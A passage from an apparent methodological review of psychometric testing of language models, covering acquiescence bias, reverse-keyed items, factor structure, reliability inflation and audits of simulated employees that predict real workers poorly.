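|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change | 0.894 | 0.853 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| Confidence with computers | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.906 | 0.819 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.000 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.390 |

The two new questionnaires passed the scalar step only if we accept a fall of 0.011, slightly above the limit of 0.010. All four questionnaires failed the residual step, partly because each simulated answer is an average over three versions of the prompt, which removes noise that human answers contain.

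The study did not model response style, and it mentions no reverse-keyed items. If the items all point in the same direction, passing the scalar invariance step does not rule out a difference in acquiescence.

A model can also fit well when the simulated dimensions are of little use for telling people apart. In the computer study, the researchers gave each simulated participant the age and gender of a real one. The simulated score for online communication correlated at 0.30 with the real person's communication score, but at 0.35 with the real person's problem-solving score. All six simulated scores correlated most strongly with real problem-solving. Six factors fitted the simulated answers, with a CFI of 0.945, but they carried nearly the same information about real people because the prompts gave only age and gender.

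Richer prompts don't guarantee invariance either. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether simulated versions of particular people group the items of a Big Five inventory as people do. With demographic information alone, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b reproduced the human grouping, and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so after one reverse-keyed openness item was removed. Qwen 3.5 Plus failed outright when its prompt included the person's results from experiments on heuristics and biases.

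Many of the removed items are reverse-keyed, including four agreeableness items for Qwen. Directional bias or misreading could cause this. Either way, removing items until the test passes also removes the best evidence about response style.

### A general factor that is too strong

The audit of simulated employees that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė published in August 2026 covers far more recent models. They extracted three factors from each of the survey's four questionnaires and compared the loadings with those of the 263 employees. Their measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient,

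φ = Σ x_j y_j / √(Σ x_j² × Σ y_j²)

where x_j and y_j are the loadings of item j in the two groups. The coefficient is 1 if the loadings are proportional, but it can be high for uninteresting reasons. If two items have loadings of 0.6 and 0.8 in people and 0.8 and 0.6 in a model, their order is reversed and φ is still 0.96. The researchers therefore shuffled the item labels 500 times to see what congruence chance would produce:

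| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes toward change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

The factors of the performance questionnaire are clearly present in the models' answers. Of the 37 models, 30 had a valid solution, and all 30 beat chance. Work engagement had the highest raw congruence, but this is less impressive because shuffled loadings do almost as well. GPT-5.4-mini had no valid solution on three questionnaires and did not beat chance on the fourth. The researchers tried a confirmatory invariance check but dropped it because the three-factor models did not converge reliably.

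The simulated answers were also too uniform across subscales. One test divides the average correlation between items from different subscales by the average correlation within subscales, and a ratio above 0.85 suggests that the subscales are hardly distinct. Among people, 4 of 12 pairs of subscales (33 percent) exceeded that limit, compared with 67 percent in the average model. On all four questionnaires, a general factor, which influences every item, accounted for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the common variance in models than in people.

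#### Style, desirability or something real?

The audit's factor analyses contain no style factor, so the general factor could in principle be directional bias. The negative correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are evidence against this, because they would be positive if the general factor were a tendency to agree. This evidence does not apply to two of the questionnaires, which have no reverse-keyed items.

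Desirability is a more plausible explanation. If a model represents a persona as hardworking, it may give favourable answers about both core tasks and helping colleagues, which people rate more independently. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė propose a mechanism of this kind, along with the reuse of earlier answers, but have not tested either. Some of the general factor may also be real, since people who like their work tend to perform better on several measures, but that cannot explain why the factor is stronger in models than in people.

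Plisiecki and colleagues found an even broader dimension among default models, which explained 47.1 percent of the variance across 45 questionnaires, compared with 12.0 percent for the second dimension. They gave each model one score per questionnaire, based on the strongest dimension in the answers to that questionnaire, and then analysed the 45 scores together. They did not include a style factor.

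This method could turn directional bias into a general factor. The strongest dimension in a questionnaire may not be the trait it is meant to measure. If the strongest dimension in most of the questionnaires is bias, as Meyer and colleagues' results would suggest, then many of the 45 scores measure the same bias and will correlate.

Evidence suggests that bias does not fully explain the general dimension. Some items about emotional overwhelm correlated positively with it, and some about impulsivity and loneliness correlated negatively, whereas a pure tendency to agree would give every item a correlation of the same sign. Among the 289 items that human raters judged on six properties, items about inner life had higher correlations with the dimension (a standardized coefficient of 0.23), and socially desirable items had lower ones (−0.41).

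These ratings explained 22.1 percent of the differences between items. They can help explain why one item correlates more strongly than another, but a general tendency to agree would move the average correlation away from zero, which the ratings cannot detect. Averaging the correlations over many balanced items would be a simple check. Another would be to use the Gavagai scale, one of the 45 questionnaires, which asks about a meaningless word. A model can hardly have a real attitude toward gavagai, so a strong relation between this scale and the general dimension would suggest response style.

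### Some models may need a different model

All the factor models discussed so far assume that respondents differ by degree. That assumption poorly fits the five language models in Meyer and colleagues' panel that gave the same answer to every item. The random-intercept model assumes some error on each item, and these five language models' answers show none.

A mixture model allows for this by dividing respondents into classes with different response models. The probability of a respondent's answers is then

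π × P(answers, constant class) + (1 − π) × P(answers, trait-and-style class)

where π is the share of constant responders. Tijmstra, Bolsinova and Jeon (2018), in *General mixture item response models with different item response structures*, developed a general version of this idea and describe earlier models with a class in which the trait has no influence on the answers. Their own example concerns the midpoint. One class uses it as a position between agreeing and disagreeing, and the other as a way not to answer. The data of Sühr and colleagues could contain the same mixture, since both neutral answers and failures to answer became 3s.

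More complicated classes need more data. Tijmstra and colleagues simulated 500 respondents, a quarter of whom used the midpoint to avoid answering. Their method identified only 39 percent of that quarter with 20 items, but 82 percent with 40. When there was no second class, the method almost never found one. A panel of 56 language models is much too small to fit two classes with separate parameters for every item, but a constant class needs almost no parameters, because the model only has to estimate each member's usual answer.

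A longer questionnaire also makes it easier to tell constant responders from strongly biased ones. Suppose a model chooses answer 4 on 18 of 20 items. Assume that constant responders choose their most frequent answer, here 4, on 95 percent of items, that strongly biased respondents choose it on 70 percent, and that the other four answers are equally likely in both cases. The observed answers are then about seven times as likely from a constant responder as from a strongly biased one. With 300 items in the same proportions, they are more than a trillion times as likely.

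For the panel of 56, a mixture model would complement a continuous style dimension but couldn't replace it. Forward and reverse means still correlated positively without the five constant responders, so the remaining language models evidently differ in how biased they are.

### What a fair test would need

The first requirement is enough respondents. Cipriani and colleagues cite guidelines of ten respondents per item, or at least about 300 in total. The BFI-2 has 60 items, so it would need 600 respondents, six times as many as Sühr and colleagues had. The 244 default models that Zierahn and colleagues tested would be enough for about 24 items, or fewer if one counts the 49 model families instead. Fixing the loadings in advance, as Meyer and colleagues did, reduces the number of respondents needed but requires stronger assumptions. Personas make it easy to get thousands of respondents, but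 if they all come from one model, that model's constant bias would not appear in the covariances, so the sample also has to include many models.

The questionnaire should have about as many forward-keyed as reverse-keyed items for each trait, with few negations and similar desirability in both sets. The analysis should treat the answers as ordered categories. Many language models almost never choose an endpoint, so researchers may have to merge rare categories. If they do, they should merge the same categories in the human data.

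A human control group of the same size would show how much of the failure comes from the sample size. Sühr and colleagues could have drawn 100 people at random, fitted the same models to their answers, and repeated this many times. If the acquiescence model rarely converged for 100 people either, we could conclude little from its failure for GPT-4.

Finally, the competing models should be compared on how well they predict held-out answers. A researcher could hide a fifth of each respondent's answers, fit every model to the rest, and compare the predictions for the hidden part. The candidates should include item averages alone, a trait, a random intercept, both together, a desirability factor, and a class of constant responders. If a language model agrees with nearly everything, its answers to oppositely worded items contradict each other, so a trait-only model would place it near the middle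 of the trait and predict ordinary answers to the hidden items. A random-intercept model would predict high answers to the hidden items, whichever way they are worded. Extra parameters would help a model only if they improved its predictions, and the comparison would work even for models as different as a factor and a mixture of classes.

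## What separating style from trait achieves

Separating style from trait can change a respondent's score, the apparent reliability of a questionnaire, and the conclusions researchers draw from correlations between scales. The size of these changes depends largely on the share of reverse-keyed items.

### When the score changes

Write p for the share of reverse-keyed items on a scale. After recoding, a respondent with trait level θ and bias b averages θ + b on the forward-keyed items and θ − b on the reverse-keyed ones. The average of all recoded answers is therefore

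score = (1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

For the respondent in the earlier example, with a trait level of 3.4 and a bias of 0.8, the formula gives:

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Part of the bias that stays in the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80 | 4.20 |
| 0.2 | +0.48 | 3.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.40 |
| 0.8 | −0.48 | 2.92 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 2.60 |

On a balanced scale, correcting for bias leaves the score unchanged, because recoding has already removed the bias. On a scale without reverse-keyed items, all of the bias stays in the score, but the answers give no reliable way to estimate it. Correction can therefore improve individual scores only on scales that have some reverse-keyed items but are not balanced.

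Even there, correction adds noise, because the trait estimate gives the reverse-keyed items half of the total weight, however few there are. Suppose a scale has ten items, two of them reverse-keyed, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 1 point. The noise variance is 1/10 = 0.10 for the ordinary score and (1/8 + 1/2)/4 = 0.16 for the corrected one. The ordinary score also contains 60 percent of the bias. Correction is worthwhile only if the bias has a standard deviation of more than about 0.4 points across respondents. A model that estimates all the variances can choose better weights, but the trade-off between bias and noise remains.

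In simulations of human answers, Nieto and colleagues found that adding a random intercept improved the model's fit but did not help to recover respondents' uncontaminated scores. The formula predicts this result for acquiescence on a balanced scale.

The questionnaires in the language model studies differ widely in their share of reverse-keyed items. In the IPIP-NEO-300, between 40 and 60 percent of each trait's items are reverse-keyed, so a bias of 0.8 moves a score by at most 0.16 points. In the Lithuanian employee survey, 5 of the 18 items on attitudes toward change are reverse-keyed, and the same bias would move the score by 0.36 points. The survey's scales for work performance and work engagement have no reverse-keyed items, so the bias would move those scores by the full 0.8 points.

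### Why bias looks like reliability

Alpha depends on the number of items and on the average correlation between them after recoding. Suppose respondents to a ten-item scale differ only in bias, and their raw answers to any two items correlate at 0.5. If all the items are forward-keyed, alpha is 0.91, which most researchers consider excellent.

On a balanced ten-item scale, recoding reverses the sign of the correlation for every pair of opposite-keyed items. There are 25 such pairs and 20 same-keyed ones, so if every correlation is 0.5 before recoding, the average afterwards is (20 × 0.5 − 25 × 0.5)/45 = −0.056. Alpha is then 10 × (−0.056)/(1 − 9 × 0.056) = −1.11, which is negative because the recoded items correlate negatively on average.

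Most populations differ in both trait and bias. If the trait accounts for a share t of the variance of a single answer and the bias for a share s, the average correlation between k recoded items is

t + s × (k(1 − 2p)² − 1) / (k − 1)

The trait contributes t whatever the keying, while the contribution of the bias falls from s on an all-forward scale to slightly below zero on a balanced one. The table applies this to ten items and the two invented populations from earlier, assuming that noise makes up half the variance of each answer. It also shows how much of the variance in the scale score really comes from the trait:

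| | Alpha, all forward | Trait share of score, all forward | Alpha, balanced | Trait share of score, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A (mostly trait) | 0.91 | 73% | 0.86 | 89% |
| Population B (mostly bias) | 0.91 | 18% | 0.37 | 67% |
| Bias only | 0.91 | 0% | −1.11 | 0% |

Alpha overstates reliability on the all-forward scale because it includes bias as reliable variance, and it can understate reliability on the balanced scale because the bias adds variance to the individual items but cancels out in their sum. A model that separates trait from bias gives the correct shares of variance on the balanced scale, so it can be useful even where it leaves every score unchanged.

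#### Twenty-nine scales and tasks

Meyer and colleagues used real data to examine how consistency depends on keying. They used the five personality scales and 24 measures of risk preference, which ranged from questionnaires to choices between lotteries. The share of reverse-keyed items varied from zero to one half. For comparison, 1,507 people had completed the risk measures.

On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the language models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and alpha lay between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales and tasks, the average correlation was about zero. Alpha was negative on some of these and as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task.

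For language models, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and consistency was −0.95 (95% interval −0.98 to −0.90). For people, it was −0.41 (−0.68 to −0.05). People were less consistent than the models on scales with only forward-keyed items and more consistent on balanced scales.

The result for language models hardly changed across the ten prompting conditions. In some of these, a real person's recorded answers came before each item, so that the model continued a human questionnaire. The correlation also differed by no more than 0.09 between models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

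A correlation measures how closely points follow a line, so the difference between −0.95 and −0.41 does not show how much more steeply consistency falls in language models. The human results may scatter more around the line because some scales measure their trait better than others. The balanced scales are better evidence because bias cannot make answers look consistent there. People's answers remained consistent on those scales, but the models' consistency almost disappeared.

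Balanced measures may also differ from all-forward ones in topic and format. A cleaner test would use one questionnaire, removing randomly chosen reverse-keyed items from a single personality scale in steps and recalculating alpha after each step. The IPIP-NEO-300 scales are long enough for this, and the existing answers would suffice.

A long scale can still give a usable score when the average correlation between items is near zero. With 60 items, an average correlation of 0.01 gives an alpha of 0.38, but 0.05 gives 0.76. Researchers who want to know whether a model panel's trait scores are usable should therefore estimate the trait's share of the score variance for each scale.

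### Two profiles from one questionnaire

Trait scores from forward-keyed items alone and from reverse-keyed items alone differ by twice the response-style bias, so whoever selects the items can influence the resulting profile.

Suppose a language model is at the midpoint of every trait and has a bias of 0.8. If the survey uses only forward-keyed items for agreeableness and only reverse-keyed items for neuroticism, the model scores 3.8 on agreeableness and 2.2 on neuroticism, so it looks friendly and calm. With the opposite selection, the two scores swap and it looks unfriendly and anxious.

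Meyer and colleagues compared forward-only and reverse-only profiles on the 14 measures that have both kinds of item. These are the five personality traits, seven scales for impulsivity and sensation seeking, and two sets of gambles. The average size of the bias, which determines the gap between the two profiles, was:

| | Average absolute bias |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0.09 |
| Proprietary models | 0.23 |
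| Open models | 0.48 |
| All models, personality | 0.30 |
| All models, risk | 0.51 |

The biases of individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. These values must be in a different unit from the profiles, which the paper draws on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper equates the gap between the profiles with twice the bias, so a bias of 0.99 would produce a gap almost twice as wide as the scale. This does not affect the comparison between groups, where the open models had about five times the bias of the average person and the proprietary models had about two and a half times.

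Averaging across people again makes humans look less biased than individuals are, because opposite biases cancel. The figure for risk may also partly reflect real preferences. In one set of gambles, the position of the risky option changed with whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a respondent who avoids risk for gains and accepts it for losses would show a gap there without any bias.

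Meyer and colleagues conclude that researchers need to re-evaluate the psychological profiles and reliability figures published for language models. Re-evaluation matters most for questionnaires with only forward-keyed items, where a stable and apparently reliable profile may not reflect any trait.

### What correction changes in human data

Bias also affects correlations between scales. If two traits are unrelated and the same bias affects both questionnaires, the covariance of the scores is

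(1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂) × σ²_b

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of reverse-keyed items. The covariance is zero if either scale is balanced. With two long all-forward scales, unrelated traits would appear to correlate at 0.1/0.5 = 0.20 in population A and at 0.4/0.5 = 0.80 in population B.

Human respondents are closer to population A, which helps explain why correcting for style often achieves little with them. Plieninger (2018), in *Towards a deeper understanding of response styles through psychometrics*, summarizes simulations of answers contaminated by acquiescence and extreme responding. In many situations, ignoring both styles caused only small or negligible errors in statistics such as alpha and correlations. The errors were larger when trait and style were more strongly correlated, because style then adds to the covariance through its relation to the trait as well as through its own variance.

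Wetzel, Böhnke and Rose (2016) compared several corrections in *A Simulation Study on Methods of Correcting for the Effects of Extreme Response Style*. A model with one latent variable for the trait and one for extreme responding estimated trait scores best, but only slightly better than a model that ignored style. When the trait and the style were unrelated or weakly related, extreme responding had little effect on the trait estimates.

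Small changes in scores could still matter if an employer hires everyone above a cut-off. Quirk (2023) simulated such decisions in *IRTree selection validity in presence of extreme response styles*, comparing an item response tree with a generalized partial credit model that had no style variable. When respondents had extreme styles, the tree selected people more accurately and produced far fewer cases of adverse impact, where a selection procedure disadvantages one group. Without extreme styles, the two models did about equally well. On real answers to a temperament questionnaire, the tree fitted better, but the two models selected nearly the same people.

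Some human evidence is more favourable to correction. Zhang and Wang found that corrected trait scores were unrelated to style, which supports the validity of those scores but does not necessarily show that they are better than ordinary ones. Simulations by Schoenmakers and colleagues also illustrate that comparisons between groups with different average styles are more sensitive than comparisons within a group.

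These results do not carry over directly to language models. Effects were small in the human simulations, under conditions meant to resemble human answers, but bias accounts for a much larger share of the differences in a panel of default language models. Correction could therefore matter more for language models, if there is a trait to recover.

### Predicting real employees

The two audits of simulated employees tested whether researchers can use a language model's answers in place of human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to the simulated employees from each language model, predicting work performance from work engagement and attitudes toward change. They then used each regression to predict the performance scores of held-out real employees.

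The measure of success is R². It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average, and negative for worse ones. The October audit, *Probable but Not Valid*, reports these values:

| Answers used to fit the regression | R² for real employees |
|---|---|
| Other real employees | 0.28 |
| Jev 1.13 (decision model) | 0.30 |
| Median of 47 generative models | 0.10 |
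| MiniMax M3 | −0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.79 |

Only 25 of the 47 generative models did better than predicting the average for everyone. MiniMax M3 did not, although it had the best overall score of any generative model in the audit for resembling people's answers. Each regression used about 100 simulated employees and a single group of real ones, so differences of less than about 0.1 mean little.

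These tests used ordinary scale scores that were not corrected for style, so they do not show how much correction would help. *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited*, a study of the performance questionnaire that the audits use, notes that acquiescence can weaken the prediction of outcomes. Acquiescence can also exaggerate relations between positively worded scales.

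One way a regression can fail is by predicting too high or too low for everyone. A constant error of c human standard deviations lowers R² by c², so an error of half a standard deviation lowers it by 0.25, almost the entire 0.28. A bias shared by all simulated employees could cause such an error without changing any correlation. Removing the bias through style correction would help, but so would shifting the predictions to match the average of a small human sample.

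The regression may also give the predictors the wrong weights, which adding or subtracting a constant cannot correct. This is the problem with GPT-5.4-mini. In its answers, attitudes toward change correlate with performance at 0.75, compared with 0.37 among people. These attitudes also predict performance better than engagement does, whereas among people engagement is the better predictor.

The bias is also hard to estimate in this survey because only the two questionnaires about change have reverse-keyed items. A researcher could estimate each simulated employee's bias from those two and subtract it from the other scores, after allowing for the different scale lengths. This correction assumes that the same bias applies to all four questionnaires, and it would leave the effects of social desirability in the trait scores.

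#### Effects that people do not show

The audits also tested for mediation, in which one variable is related to another through a third. In the human data, employees with more positive attitudes toward change are more engaged in their work, and more engaged employees report better performance. This indirect effect is the product of the two standardized relations, 0.42 × 0.39 = 0.16. The median model in the August audit had an indirect effect of 0.42.

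An exaggerated effect at least has the right direction. To test whether models also produce effects that are absent in people, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė chose seven paths without a significant indirect effect in the human data. Four of the seven were significant in the models' pooled answers. The median model showed two false paths, and GPT-5.4-mini showed six. In the October audit, which also required an effect above 0.10, the median was again two, and six of the 47 generative models had none.

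A path can count as false even if the human and simulated effects do not differ significantly, since the human effect may be small rather than zero. This makes the exact counts uncertain, but GPT-5.4-mini's six out of seven would be hard to explain this way.

Directional bias is able to create false paths. Suppose three all-forward scales measure unrelated traits, and bias accounts for a share s of the variance in each score. Every pair of scales then correlates at s, and the indirect effect is

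s × s/(1 + s) = s² / (1 + s)

With s = 0.5, the bias creates an indirect effect of 0.17, as large as the real effect among the Lithuanian employees. With s = 0.1, the effect is less than 0.01. If the scales were balanced, the bias would create no indirect effect.

Pooling answers from many models makes this problem worse, because each model's constant bias becomes a difference between respondents. This may partly explain why the pooled data showed more false paths than the typical model, although the pooled sample was also much larger. Running the same test on bias-corrected scores would show how many of the false paths come from directional bias. Any that remained would have another cause, such as desirability.

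### Correction or diagnosis?

Separating style from trait can serve as a correction, which recovers a trait that style has obscured, or as a diagnosis, which shows how much trait variance there was. Researchers who study people usually want the correction, because they have good reasons to believe that the trait exists.

For language models without personas, the evidence suggests that separating style from trait shows how little trait signal the data contain, rather than recovering hidden personality differences. Ordinary scores on the IPIP-NEO-300 were already nearly free of directional bias because its scales have almost equal numbers of positively and negatively keyed items. If bias had been obscuring clear personality differences between models, those scores should have revealed them. Instead, the trait estimates clustered near the midpoint and answers to different items hardly correlated.

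The models may still have personality traits, since strong response bias leaves little room on the scale for traits to appear in their answers. Ten proprietary models are also too few to show whether better models differ more clearly in the traits themselves.

With personas, by contrast, researchers write the persona text to create trait differences. A model's constant bias hardly affects comparisons between its own personas, so correcting for it is useful mainly when a researcher compares average scores across models, or between a model and people, on an unbalanced scale. The correction cannot add individual differences that the persona text never contained.

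Even a clear diagnosis does not show whether the problem lies with the questionnaire or the model. Meyer and colleagues point out that many items written for humans assume the respondent has a body or a will of their own, so a language model could have stable dispositions that these items miss. It could also lack human-like dispositions, since its behaviour depends heavily on context. They warn against concluding that language models have no dispositions at all, and the stable differences in how models rate particular words support this warning.

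Another method collects open-ended responses to many paraphrases of a statement, identifies the position behind each response, and models the influence of the prompt. It doesn't use a rating scale, so a preference for certain numbers on the scale can't affect the results.

#### A test against behaviour

The correction would be most convincing if corrected scores predicted what a model does outside the questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that models' self-reported traits correlate only weakly with their behaviour. Directional bias could be part of the reason. If bias is unrelated to the behaviour, it weakens the correlation by a factor of

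√(σ²_θ / (σ²_θ + σ²_b))

on a long all-forward scale. In population B, this factor is √(0.1/0.5) = 0.45, so a true correlation of 0.50 between trait and behaviour would appear as 0.22.

A researcher could give many models a balanced questionnaire and observe a related behaviour, such as how often each model takes risks in a realistic task. The forward-keyed items alone would give an uncorrected score, and all the items would give a corrected one. If the corrected score predicted behaviour clearly better, there would be a trait worth recovering. If both scores predicted it equally badly, the questionnaire would probably be measuring the wrong thing, or nothing stable.

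### Measuring the bias for its own sake

One could also object that the bias deserves as much attention as the trait. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* summarizes research finding that people's response styles are consistent across questionnaires about different traits. If a fairly stable bias is the largest difference between language models, treating it only as an error discards most of what the questionnaire measured.

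The bias is easier to measure than the trait in such a panel. On a balanced ten-item scale in population B, each respondent's bias estimate would have a reliability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05) = 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the trait estimate.

Meyer and colleagues extend their recommendations to language models used as raters, where knowing the bias could be useful. If a model rates every student essay half a point too high, a researcher can subtract half a point. But this correction works only if the bias is the same in the new task, which is doubtful because the models' biases varied so much between questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

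Researchers can easily test whether the bias carries over to ratings of essays or words. They can estimate each model's bias on a balanced questionnaire, then check whether it predicts how high that model's ratings are compared with other models' ratings.
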